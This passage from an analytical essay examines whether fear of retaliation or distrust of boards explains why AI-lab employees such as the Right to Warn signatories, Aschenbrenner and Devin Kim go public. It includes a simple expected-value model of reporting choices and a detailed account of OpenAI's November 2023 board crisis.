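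They then argue that the companies know a great deal about the capabilities of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Employees could share it, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues." They add that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects reports of illegal activity, and many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated. They write that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation" only after making these points.

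The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
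3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which they can raise concerns with any of these bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth principle, the signatories accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they want employees to remain free to go to the public. So they are willing to use a board channel, but want one that conceals the sender and also reaches people outside the board.

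Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on colleagues keeping each other's confidences. He called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation" of trust, TIME reported. This is a real drawback of public disclosure, because engineers may stop writing down frank doubts about a model if they expect to read them in a newspaper, and those doubts are what a safety team most needs. The signatories' offer to use an anonymous process first partly answers the objection, though Achiam could fairly reply that they had published before such a process existed.

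Other critics found the letter too timid. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist who directs a centre for the safety of machine intelligence at Northwestern University, argued in *The Open Letter* that the signatories should have described the dangers of AI instead of complaining about legal agreements. He thought that talented people would always find other work. "What have they got to lose? Everything? Sure," he wrote. He thereby conceded most of the signatories' case, since many people would stay quiet to avoid losing everything, however good their career prospects. Five of the 13 signatories still worked for the companies they were criticising.

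Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the charges seemed thin. In the *New York Times* article that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' own agreements might have forbidden them to say more. If so, the agreements made their public case less convincing as well as riskier. But one would also expect vague charges from people with little to reveal, and an outsider couldn't tell which explanation was right.

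OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". By then it had set up its Integrity Line, which met only part of the second request.

### An employee who did write to directors

The agreements and the letter mostly concern the risks of speaking outside the company, while Leopold Aschenbrenner's story is about the risks of approaching the board. He joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which Jan Leike co-led, in 2023, and OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He gave his account that June in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

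Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its algorithmic secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, and most of them called it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of directors. The board apparently pressed the executives about security. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy with him, and human resources gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board.

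He also admitted to Patel that he had not always been diplomatic. OpenAI had promoted him only a few months before dismissing him, so poor performance is an unlikely explanation, but executives may have found him difficult for reasons other than the memo.

The events that led to Aschenbrenner's dismissal began with a conversation with a company lawyer. He said the lawyer asked about his views on AI progress and government involvement, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had done when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. OpenAI then searched his digital records and found that he had shared a document about safety planning with three outside researchers. He said he had removed a sensitive reference first and that colleagues often shared ideas this way. OpenAI considered it a leak, citing a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. It also accused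 him of being unforthcoming during the investigation because he hadn't at first remembered who had received the document. The company objected to some of his conversations about policy as well.

The Information, which broke the news, reported that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, another researcher who had spent time on the safety team, for alleged leaking. It described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. That alliance suggests a third possible motive for dismissing him, besides the leak and the memo, and the lawyer's alleged questions about loyalty fit it fairly well.

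OpenAI denies that Aschenbrenner lost his job because of the memo. In a *Fortune* profile of him, Goldman (2025) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the concerns he raised internally, including with the board, "did not lead to his separation". The company also disagreed with many of his later claims about its security and his departure.

Transformer's headline, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, simplifies what he told Patel. He said OpenAI told him he would only have been warned for the alleged leak if he had not already been warned over the memo. By his account, writing to the directors turned a minor offence into a dismissal, but in OpenAI's version the memo played no such part. Both sides seem to accept that he raised his concerns with the board and that the company gave a leak as its reason for dismissing him.

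Patel suggested, as a possible defence of the company, that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the normal chain of command. Executives can reasonably want to hear about a security problem before the directors do, but Aschenbrenner said he had already shown the memo to members of the leadership. A board that hears only from executives also cannot supervise them. A formal warning for giving directors accurate information about security would be hard to justify. OpenAI's statement, as Goldman quotes it, does not mention the warning.

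The memo's writer was also easy to identify. Executives already had copies, so they could guess where the questions came from when directors began asking about security. An anonymous hotline would hardly have helped. This is a common problem for specialists, because a detailed report on a narrow subject often identifies its author.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, it is the best evidence that fear can keep people from going to the board. It also suggests that the board acted on his report. A colleague who heard the story might conclude both that directors listen and that writing to them is dangerous. The story could deter employees whether or not it is accurate, since those deciding whether to contact a director would have heard his detailed account and a brief denial.

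He left shortly before his first equity was due to vest. OpenAI still offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed an exit agreement, but he declined. He told his story publicly only after the company had dismissed him, when his job was no longer at risk.

### Dismissals after concerns about safety

Devin Kim's accusation against xAI involves executives more than directors. Kim is an engineer whom xAI hired in 2024 and soon promoted to a leadership position. In June 2026, he sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court. He alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his attempts to introduce safety measures for the chatbot Grok, even though Elon Musk expected the company to test safety properly. Ba dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before Kim was to present on AI safety to the company's leaders, according to the Reuters report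 in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the report contains only Kim's side. He is asking for an unspecified sum in damages, and he filed the suit three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public for the first time, when publicity would have given him the most leverage. None of this makes his claims false. He had recently become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, so he could also afford to make an enemy of a former employer.

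If the allegations are true, Kim suffered retaliation for using an internal channel, and his supervisor stopped the concern before it reached senior leadership. A board channel would have helped him only if it bypassed Ba. Kim's lawyers also argue that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would break the law. They have a practical reason to argue this, since an employee's legal protection often depends on a link between the concern and illegal conduct.

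Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI dismissed three more safety employees in the autumn of 2026 and answered their open letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

Lukasz Krupski's experience at Tesla, which is not among the leading AI developers, suggests that retaliation can harm employees even when they win their legal cases. AIWI says Tesla placed him under surveillance and disciplined him after he reported safety problems. He won both legal cases he brought and received about £10,000, but was still unemployed when AIWI published his story. Of the six named people in AIWI's collection, only one still works for the company they criticised, though several of the others left by choice.

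In all these cases, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether raising a concern caused the dismissal. A company rarely says that it is punishing someone for raising a concern, and an employee who raises concerns may also break rules, perform badly or quarrel with a manager. Outsiders would need to know how the company treated similar employees who did the same things without complaining, and they almost never have that information.

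### Can a source at OpenAI stay anonymous?

Employees can lower their risk by speaking anonymously, but how much this protects them depends on how well the company can identify who leaked. The Information reported in early 2026 that OpenAI uses a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks, with access to internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. The system looks for files and channels containing the published information and lists who could see them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*.

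Comparing who had access to each leaked detail quickly narrows the search for a source. Suppose an article draws on a test report that 40 people could open and a discussion in a channel with 25 members. If only four people had access to both, the security team has four people to question. A source can avoid this by revealing only facts widely known within the company, but a story based on those is less useful to a journalist.

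The Information's story relied on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone in this way. The Decoder published no reply from the company. Any AI developer also has legitimate reasons to trace leaks, because foreign governments and competitors want its secrets. Aschenbrenner himself complained in his memo that OpenAI's security was too lax. Still, an engineer who wants to tell a reporter about a rushed safety test cannot count on the security team to treat this differently from stealing a trade secret.

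Leak-tracing makes anonymous disclosure to the press riskier. An employee who writes anonymously to a director can also be identified, particularly if the director forwards the letter to executives for comment, but fewer people see the letter and the company may never try to find out who wrote it. Fear of retaliation is therefore another reason to go to the board rather than the press.

Some people who speak publicly seem to respond to the risk of retaliation by staying anonymous. The 16 anonymous AI safety disclosures that AIWI collected all date from a single year, while its six named cases span a much longer period. The Signals Network, a group that supports whistleblowers, told AIWI that many people choose anonymity because they fear retaliation.

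The signatures on the Right to Warn letter show a similar pattern. Of the eight signatories who had already left their companies, six gave their names. Of the five who still worked at one, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did, and the other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Thirteen people are too few for a reliable estimate, and they had chosen to sign a letter about retaliation. But the difference is large, and fear easily explains it, because people who had left could no longer lose their jobs.

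### How many people does fear keep quiet?

The known cases can't show whether fear of retaliation explains going public, since an employee who is frightened into silence leaves no public record. Surveys from other industries help only indirectly. EY found that just over half of hotline users had felt pressure not to report, which suggests that pressure is common in large organisations, but those people reported anyway. We would need to know how many others gave in to the pressure, and a survey of hotline users leaves them out.

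OpenAI's retreat on its exit agreements provides a rough test. In May 2024 the company told former employees that it would not take their equity for criticising it. If the threat of losing equity had been silencing many critics, many should have spoken up once it was gone. The open letter did appear within weeks, but only five former OpenAI employees signed it by name, out of the more than 500 people the agreements had reportedly bound.

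Most former employees may have had no serious criticism to make. Some, like Saunders, may have doubted the company's promise, and others may have worried about their confidentiality agreements, which remained in force. Some probably wanted to stay on good terms with former colleagues. The small number who spoke out suggests that the threat to equity was not the only thing keeping people quiet, but it doesn't show how much difference the threat made.

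### Why a frightened employee would avoid the press

The choice between the board and the press can be set out with some simple arithmetic. Let *B* be how much a fix is worth to the employee and *C* how much retaliation would cost them. Each option has some chance *p* of producing a fix and some chance *r* of bringing retaliation. The expected value of an option is then:

*pB − rC*

Going public is better than writing to the board only if:

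(*p* for going public − *p* for the board) × *B* > (*r* for going public − *r* for the board) × *C*

If going public carries the greater risk of retaliation, the right-hand side is positive. The left-hand side must then be positive too, so the employee must believe the public is more likely than the board to get the problem fixed. Greater fear raises *C*, which makes the condition harder to meet. In this model, therefore, fear alone cannot explain why an employee prefers the riskier route.

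Suppose an engineer values a fix at 100 and retaliation at −60 (the numbers are invented). The engineer thinks a report to the board has a 5% chance of producing a fix and a 30% chance of bringing retaliation, so its expected value is 5 − 18 = −13. Going public has a 25% chance of producing a fix and a 60% chance of bringing retaliation, so its expected value is 25 − 36 = −11. Both are worse than staying silent, which is worth 0, so the engineer says nothing.

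Now suppose that the engineer leaves the company, which reduces the harm from retaliation to 20. Reporting to the board is now worth 5 − 6 = −1 and going public is worth 25 − 12 = 13, so the engineer talks to a journalist. The engineer had the same opinion of the board before leaving, but the expected harm from retaliation was too great to act on it.

A more responsive board changes the result. If reporting to the board has a 30% chance of producing a fix and a 10% chance of retaliation, it is the engineer's best option both before leaving (30 − 6 = 24) and afterwards (30 − 2 = 28).

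| Situation | Report to the board | Go public | Stay silent | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still employed, unresponsive board | −13 | −11 | 0 | Stay silent |
| Has left, unresponsive board | −1 | 13 | 0 | Go public |
| Still employed, responsive board | 24 | −11 | 0 | Report to the board |
| Has left, responsive board | 28 | 13 | 0 | Report to the board |

The responsive board in this example is both safer to report to and more likely to act, so the two effects need to be separated. If the company removes all risk of retaliation for board reports but the chance of a fix stays at 5%, a report is worth 5. An engineer who still works there would then write to the board, since the alternatives are worth 0 and −11, but one who has left would still go public, which is worth 13. If the company instead raises the chance of a fix to 30% and leaves the risk of retaliation at 30%, a report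 is worth 12 before the engineer leaves and 24 afterwards, more than the alternatives in both cases.

With these numbers, current employees would go to the board if they were protected from retaliation, but only a board that acts on reports would also attract former employees. Other numbers would change the point at which each group prefers the board. A former employee facing the original 30% risk of retaliation would prefer the board if its chance of producing a fix were above 19%.

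### When fear does count against the board

An employee can try the board first and then the public, although the example treats them as alternatives. Suppose the engineer who has left writes to the unresponsive board and goes public if nothing happens. The first step is worth −1, and there is a 95% chance of needing the second, which is worth 13. The total is about 11.4, less than the 13 from going public immediately, so the engineer skips the board. If writing to the board were completely safe, trying it first would be worth about 17.4, and the engineer would do it despite expecting it to fail.

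Fear of retaliation can therefore explain why someone who already plans to go to the press doesn't go to the board first. But it changes the decision only because the board is so unlikely to act. If the chance of a fix were 30%, the engineer would write to the board first, even with the original risk of retaliation. This reasoning closely matches the offer from the Right to Warn signatories, who expected little from corporate governance but were willing to go to the board first if they could do so anonymously.

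Another exception arises when going public is safer than going to the board, since fear of retaliation then favours the press. An anonymous conversation with a journalist may expose an employee less than a signed memo to a director, especially if executives have already read the memo, as they had Aschenbrenner's. Publicity can also protect a well-known critic, because a company that fires them will have to explain its decision to reporters.

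Even then, the employee needs some hope of success. Suppose that an anonymous disclosure carries only a 15% risk of retaliation but, like the board report, has a 5% chance of producing a fix. For an engineer who still works at the company, the disclosure is worth 5 − 9 = −4, which is better than writing to the board but worse than silence. If the chance of a fix rises to 15%, the disclosure is worth 6 and becomes the best option. Such a rise could explain much of the recent growth in anonymous disclosures, even if AI employees have not become less afraid.

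Real employees don't calculate this way, and some speak out because they think the public has a right to know, whether or not it changes anything. Kokotajlo gave up what he believed was most of his family's wealth before he had decided what to say. A model with only two quantities, the chance of a fix and the chance of retaliation, leaves out such motives. But it does reflect the fact that people who speak publicly have usually accepted more danger than a private report would have involved, which many explanations based on fear leave out.

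The best-known critics also openly distrusted OpenAI's directors. Saunders told TIME that Altman felt the need to sit on every group that might oversee him, including the board and its Safety and Security Committee, and that "nobody can say no to him." The board, by contrast, had expressed full confidence in Altman after an outside law firm concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. Altman left the committee three months after Saunders spoke, but a researcher deciding where to take a concern in June 2024 would have found him on both bodies.

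## Did OpenAI's 2023 board crisis teach employees to distrust boards?

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman after two of the company's most senior people complained about him. Within days he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. This is the clearest known case of senior staff at an AI company complaining to the board. The directors took the complaints seriously, but the outcome gives employees reason to doubt that a board can hold to a decision most of the company opposes.

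Many of the details come from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. Musk, who owns a competing AI developer, accused them of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Several witnesses had a stake in OpenAI or in how people remember the crisis. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, estimated his share of the company at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

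### What did Sutskever and Murati give the directors?

Sutskever had more direct access to the board than almost any other employee because he was a director himself. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and fellow director, testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

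Sutskever spoke only to the three directors who did not work for the company: Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. After several conversations, they asked him for evidence. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, D'Angelo was most likely the one who asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent the three a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the chair of its board. Sutskever testified that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination."

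Most, perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In a 2024 message to staff, Murati wrote that she had not approached the board and had only given feedback that Altman already knew about to directors who asked for it. Her lawyer denied that she had supported the board's actions, and Sutskever's lawyer denied that his client had approached the board. Both denials appear in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical 2024 forum post that checked Toner's claims one by one. Sutskever's later testimony makes Murati's account look incomplete. He told the court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", 97.9 WEVE reported.

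Toner said in 2024 that two executives, whom she didn't name, had suddenly begun telling directors about experiences they "hadn't felt comfortable sharing before". The directors might never have seen the screenshots if they hadn't followed up with questions and a request for documents, and few engineers can expect a director to ask them for evidence.

The complaint was also unlike most safety concerns. Fortune (2023) reported that when Toner left the board in November 2023, she wrote that the directors had acted to protect their ability to supervise the company and had not wanted to slow its work. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the safe development of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. But the passages of his memo that lawyers read out in the deposition are mostly about management, such as Altman telling two research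 leaders conflicting things about how the company would run. Directors can judge that sort of complaint from text messages, but they would need technical evidence to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The crisis is therefore a poor guide to how they would have handled an engineer's worry about a launch.

### Why did Sutskever keep the memo from Altman?

Sutskever said he did not send the memo to Altman because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever also worried about leaks, so he sent the memo in a self-deleting email.

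Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but didn't think it feasible while most directors were "obviously friendly" with Altman. At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so removing him would have taken five votes. Then Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left in quick succession. By November the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and the three outsiders. Removing Altman now took four votes, so everyone except him and Brockman had to agree. One defection would have produced a tie.

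Sutskever, a co-founder who could speak at any board meeting, waited a year because he thought the directors were too close to the chief executive. This is stronger evidence for distrust of boards as an explanation than most remarks by departing employees, because he knew the directors and had watched them work. But his distrust came before the crisis, so the crisis can't have caused it. Losing money doesn't seem to have been his main worry either. When asked about the day after the dismissal, he said he had not been concerned about losing his equity.

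Secrecy weakened the memo, because Sutskever didn't check much of what he passed on. He wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he didn't ask Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, has since denied that the firm dismissed Altman, and says it asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI. Sutskever also repeated a claim about Brockman's departure from a previous employer without asking Brockman, and testified that it hadn't occurred to him to ask.

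The memo listed several colleagues the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever knew of no discussion of interviewing them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters. He also said the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

The directors could have tested the memo's claims by interviewing the people it named, but each interview would have made Altman more likely to find out. Toner said the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected him to do everything in his power to undermine them. Perhaps a more experienced board would have hired outside investigators before it voted. A board that usually learns about the company from its chief executive has few independent ways to check a complaint about him. This board relied heavily on two unhappy executives, one of whom supplied most of the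 other's evidence.

### What the directors say Altman did not tell them

Former directors have given several examples of executives filtering what reached the board. The best known is ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Toner testified that the board learned of it from social media and that she was used to directors not hearing about things, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*.

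Altman responds that ChatGPT was a low-key research release built on a model that had been available for about eight months, and that he had discussed broader release plans with the board. His account has some support. The Atlantic reported that the highest guess in an employees' betting pool was 100,000 users in ChatGPT's first week, and that many safety staff didn't notice the launch. The sceptical forum post concludes that Toner's claim is true but shows misconduct only if Altman broke a rule about what to report, and nobody has produced such a rule.

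For an employee deciding whether to rely on the board, however, it does not matter whether executives filter information in good faith or bad. Even if they thought the launch too minor to mention, the directors had no chance to ask whether the company had tested the product properly, or to notice that the executives had misjudged the launch's importance.

Toner also said that Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. OpenAI had said in February 2024, three months before her interview, that it had temporarily put the fund in his name to get started quickly and that he had no personal investment in it. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the board didn't know about the arrangement.

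A more serious accusation is that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, as the South China Morning Post reported in 2024 in *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Toner said this made it basically impossible for directors to know how well the processes worked. This is the claim most relevant to safety, but it is also among the least documented, because Toner didn't say in her interview which processes she meant or what Altman had told the board about them.

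In one possible example, reported in Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board. This internal group reviewed models before release and was not part of the board of directors. Sutskever's memo had included a section on the same subject, concerning GPT-4 Turbo and the views of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. His account doesn't corroborate Murati's, though, because he got it from her. He admitted under oath that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

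If Murati's account is right, she was told something false about a safety check even though she was chief technology officer and worked with Altman every day. Part-time directors would have been even less likely to catch the error. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that she said Altman had a wider habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

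Toner says the last straw came in October 2023, when Altman tried to have her removed from the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to the New York Times, he told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner to go, which McCauley called "absolutely false". Sutskever had also supported Toner's removal at one point, and thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. The directors objected to the alleged lie, not to Altman's wish to replace her. McCauley testified that they had little confidence in the information reaching them and so could not make informed decisions, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a 2026 TechCrunch report.

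Altman said in 2024 that he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection, and he told the jury that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who took over as directors, wrote in The Economist that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims (*OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*). They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact (quoted in Stocktwits' *Larry Summers Resigns From OpenAI Board After Trump Orders Investigation*).

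Both sets of directors may have described their own experience accurately. Taylor and Summers dealt with Altman just after the previous board had dismissed him for lack of candour, so he had strong reason to tell them more. They also seem to have paid closer attention than that board did. Sutskever said some of its members did not always attend meetings in person.

KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI accepted an advisory jury's verdict for the company and dismissed his claims. The case depended on what OpenAI's leaders owed Musk and the company's charitable mission, so the court did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his directors.

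### From dismissal to reinstatement

The board removed Altman on Friday, November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he then resigned from the company. Murati became interim chief executive. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

In a meeting after Altman's dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless he returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of a charity's duties, since OpenAI's founders set it up to benefit humanity and not to preserve itself. It was also a very alarming thing for a director to tell people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

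That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Within two days of dismissing Altman, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

About 95% of employees then signed a letter to the directors, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had promised them all jobs in a new unit under the two men. They accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI and complained that, despite many requests, "you have never provided any written evidence".

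The directors had a 52-page memo of evidence, but showing it to staff would have exposed Sutskever and Murati as sources, and parts of it would not have held up under scrutiny. They protected their sources but failed to persuade staff. Confidentiality makes it safer for an employee to report concerns to a board, but when directors take drastic action on a report they can't show anyone, the rest of the company has to take the decision on trust.

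Sutskever himself signed the letter, and testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. By November 21 the directors had agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Taylor and Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman wrote in his message to staff on returning, which OpenAI published, that the company had not lost a single employee.

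Fortune (2023) fairly described the new board as more favourable to Altman, but he didn't simply pick its members. Taylor was one of two directors the staff letter had proposed, and D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman and had probably asked for the memo. Taylor and Summers have also pointed out that the outgoing directors, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve.

### What the outside review found

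In December, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings, a few paragraphs long. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had described its reasons accurately in public. It also found that the board had moved too fast to conduct a full inquiry, had not given important parties advance notice, and had not let Altman respond. The firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

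Many readers inferred too much from the finding that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when nothing obliges it to. The finding does not establish that Altman had been honest, and the summary does not address whether the directors' loss of trust was justified.

The summary also states that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. This fits what Toner wrote on leaving the board and counts against the popular story that safety-minded directors tried to stop a dangerous technology. Still, a board that can't trust its chief executive's account of safety processes has a safety problem, even if it isn't worried about any particular model.

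OpenAI did not release the full report to the public or its own employees, which Toner and McCauley criticised in The Economist. The sceptical forum post replied that companies seldom publish internal investigations and that the old board had said little about its own reasons. Both points are reasonable, but an employee who wanted to know what happens to someone who complains to the board would have found no answer in the summary, which doesn't assess any of Sutskever's or Murati's claims.

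There is also no good evidence that the review was a whitewash. Sutskever had more cause than most to resent the result, but he testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. However, he felt too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

When the review ended, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It elected three new directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Ordinary employees therefore gained a new way to raise concerns internally, but they had also seen a complaint from the top of the company end with Altman back on the board.

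### What did employees conclude?

No one surveyed OpenAI's staff on whether the crisis had changed their view of boards, and most who have spoken about it are critics who left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned five months after the crisis, has remarked on the removal of safety-minded directors, a description that fits Toner and McCauley. William Saunders complained that nobody could say no to Altman. The Right to Warn letter, which both men signed, says that special governance structures are not enough.

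Other critics focused more on Altman and his executives than on the board. When Jan Leike left in May 2024, he complained that management had not given his team the resources it had promised, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years, wrote that Altman had always been nice to him but had lied to him on various occasions. Neither remark shows distrust of boards. Someone who distrusts the chief executive might even turn to the board sooner, if it seemed strong enough to act.

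Two former directors, Toner and McCauley, gave some of the most damaging testimony about the board. They wrote in The Economist that OpenAI's self-governance could not "reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that they stood by Altman's dismissal as part of the board's duty to provide independent oversight, but saw his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs. Taylor agreed that AI needs effective regulation but rejected their account of the company. An employee who read the exchange would have seen two former directors warn that a board like theirs couldn't do its job, and two current directors reply that the job was being done well.

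The timing limits how much employees could have learned. Toner gave her first long interview about the crisis in May 2024, after Kokotajlo and Leike had resigned. The public didn't learn why Sutskever had hidden his memo until his deposition became available in late 2025. In November 2023, most staff knew only that the board had dismissed a popular chief executive without explaining itself, and that he had won his job back. People close to the directors or to Sutskever may have known more.

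The staff letter seems to support the opposite reading, that the directors were independent enough but had almost no support. They dismissed Altman against the wishes of most employees, which a board captured by management would not have done, and gave way when employees threatened to leave. If 95% of the staff sincerely wanted him back, the usual roles of worried employees and a board loyal to management were reversed.

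Toner disputes that the letter shows what employees really thought. She said employees had heard that the only choices were Altman's immediate return or OpenAI's destruction. Many were about to make a lot of money from a planned sale of employee shares, and others loved their teams or their work. Some, she said, had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid to be the ones who refused to support him. According to the forum post, such motives did play a part but probably don't make the letter worthless as evidence, and a journalist could probably find at least five frightened employees at almost any large company.

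The letter certainly exaggerates Altman's support. Refusing to sign became more conspicuous as more colleagues signed. A person could also want to save the company without trusting its chief executive, as Sutskever showed by signing only days after he voted to dismiss Altman for lying. Nobody knows how many others signed for similar reasons. But it is unlikely that most employees privately agreed with the board, which had given them few reasons for its decision.

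An engineer with a safety concern has little reason to write to directors who are loyal to the chief executive. If the directors are independent but weak, a report may persuade them and still achieve nothing, because they can't act against the chief executive without support from staff, investors or the public. Speaking publicly is one way to create that support, so an employee could respect the directors, believe they would listen, and still decide to talk to a journalist first. OpenAI's crisis fits this reasoning better than it fits the simpler claim that executives control their boards, although Sutskever's year of waiting suggests that this claim had been true of the same board not long before.

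### Have OpenAI's later changes answered the distrust?

Some changes after the crisis made the distrust worse. For four months in 2024, Altman sat on the Safety and Security Committee, which was supposed to check his decisions about safety. He joined it half a year after directors had accused him of withholding information. He left the committee that September, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but kept his seat on the board, as chief executives commonly do.

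The October 2025 restructuring went further by tying the committee's oversight to agreements with two attorneys general, which make the committee harder to sideline. In 2023 the board's authority rested on its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, which became almost unusable once staff threatened to leave. The committee's power to delay a release is smaller but should be easier to use, because employees are unlikely to quit en masse over a model that comes out a few weeks late.

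In his lawsuit, Musk asked the court to unwind OpenAI's conversion, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported, but his claims were dismissed, so the new structure stayed in place.

By the time of the trial, Taylor chaired both the company's board and the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls it. This makes it easier for the foundation to find out what the company is doing, but it also means that the person leading the oversight has helped make many of the decisions under review. Zico Kolter, who heads the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined it in 2026, partly offset this problem. Christiano can probably question management's technical claims in a way that few outside directors could in 2023.

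These changes do little about McCauley's complaint that directors could not trust the information they received. The committee still depends largely on managers and compliance staff to tell it about employees' concerns. OpenAI could reduce that dependence by letting employees write to the committee directly and telling them afterwards what the committee did.

OpenAI's employees do not seem to have given up on the board altogether. Seven months after the crisis, the Right to Warn signatories asked for an anonymous way to reach directors. Korbak and colleagues, whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, wrote that until then staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They published their letter, but listed the board's safety committee first among its addressees.

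## What do Frances Haugen and other technology whistleblowers show about boards?

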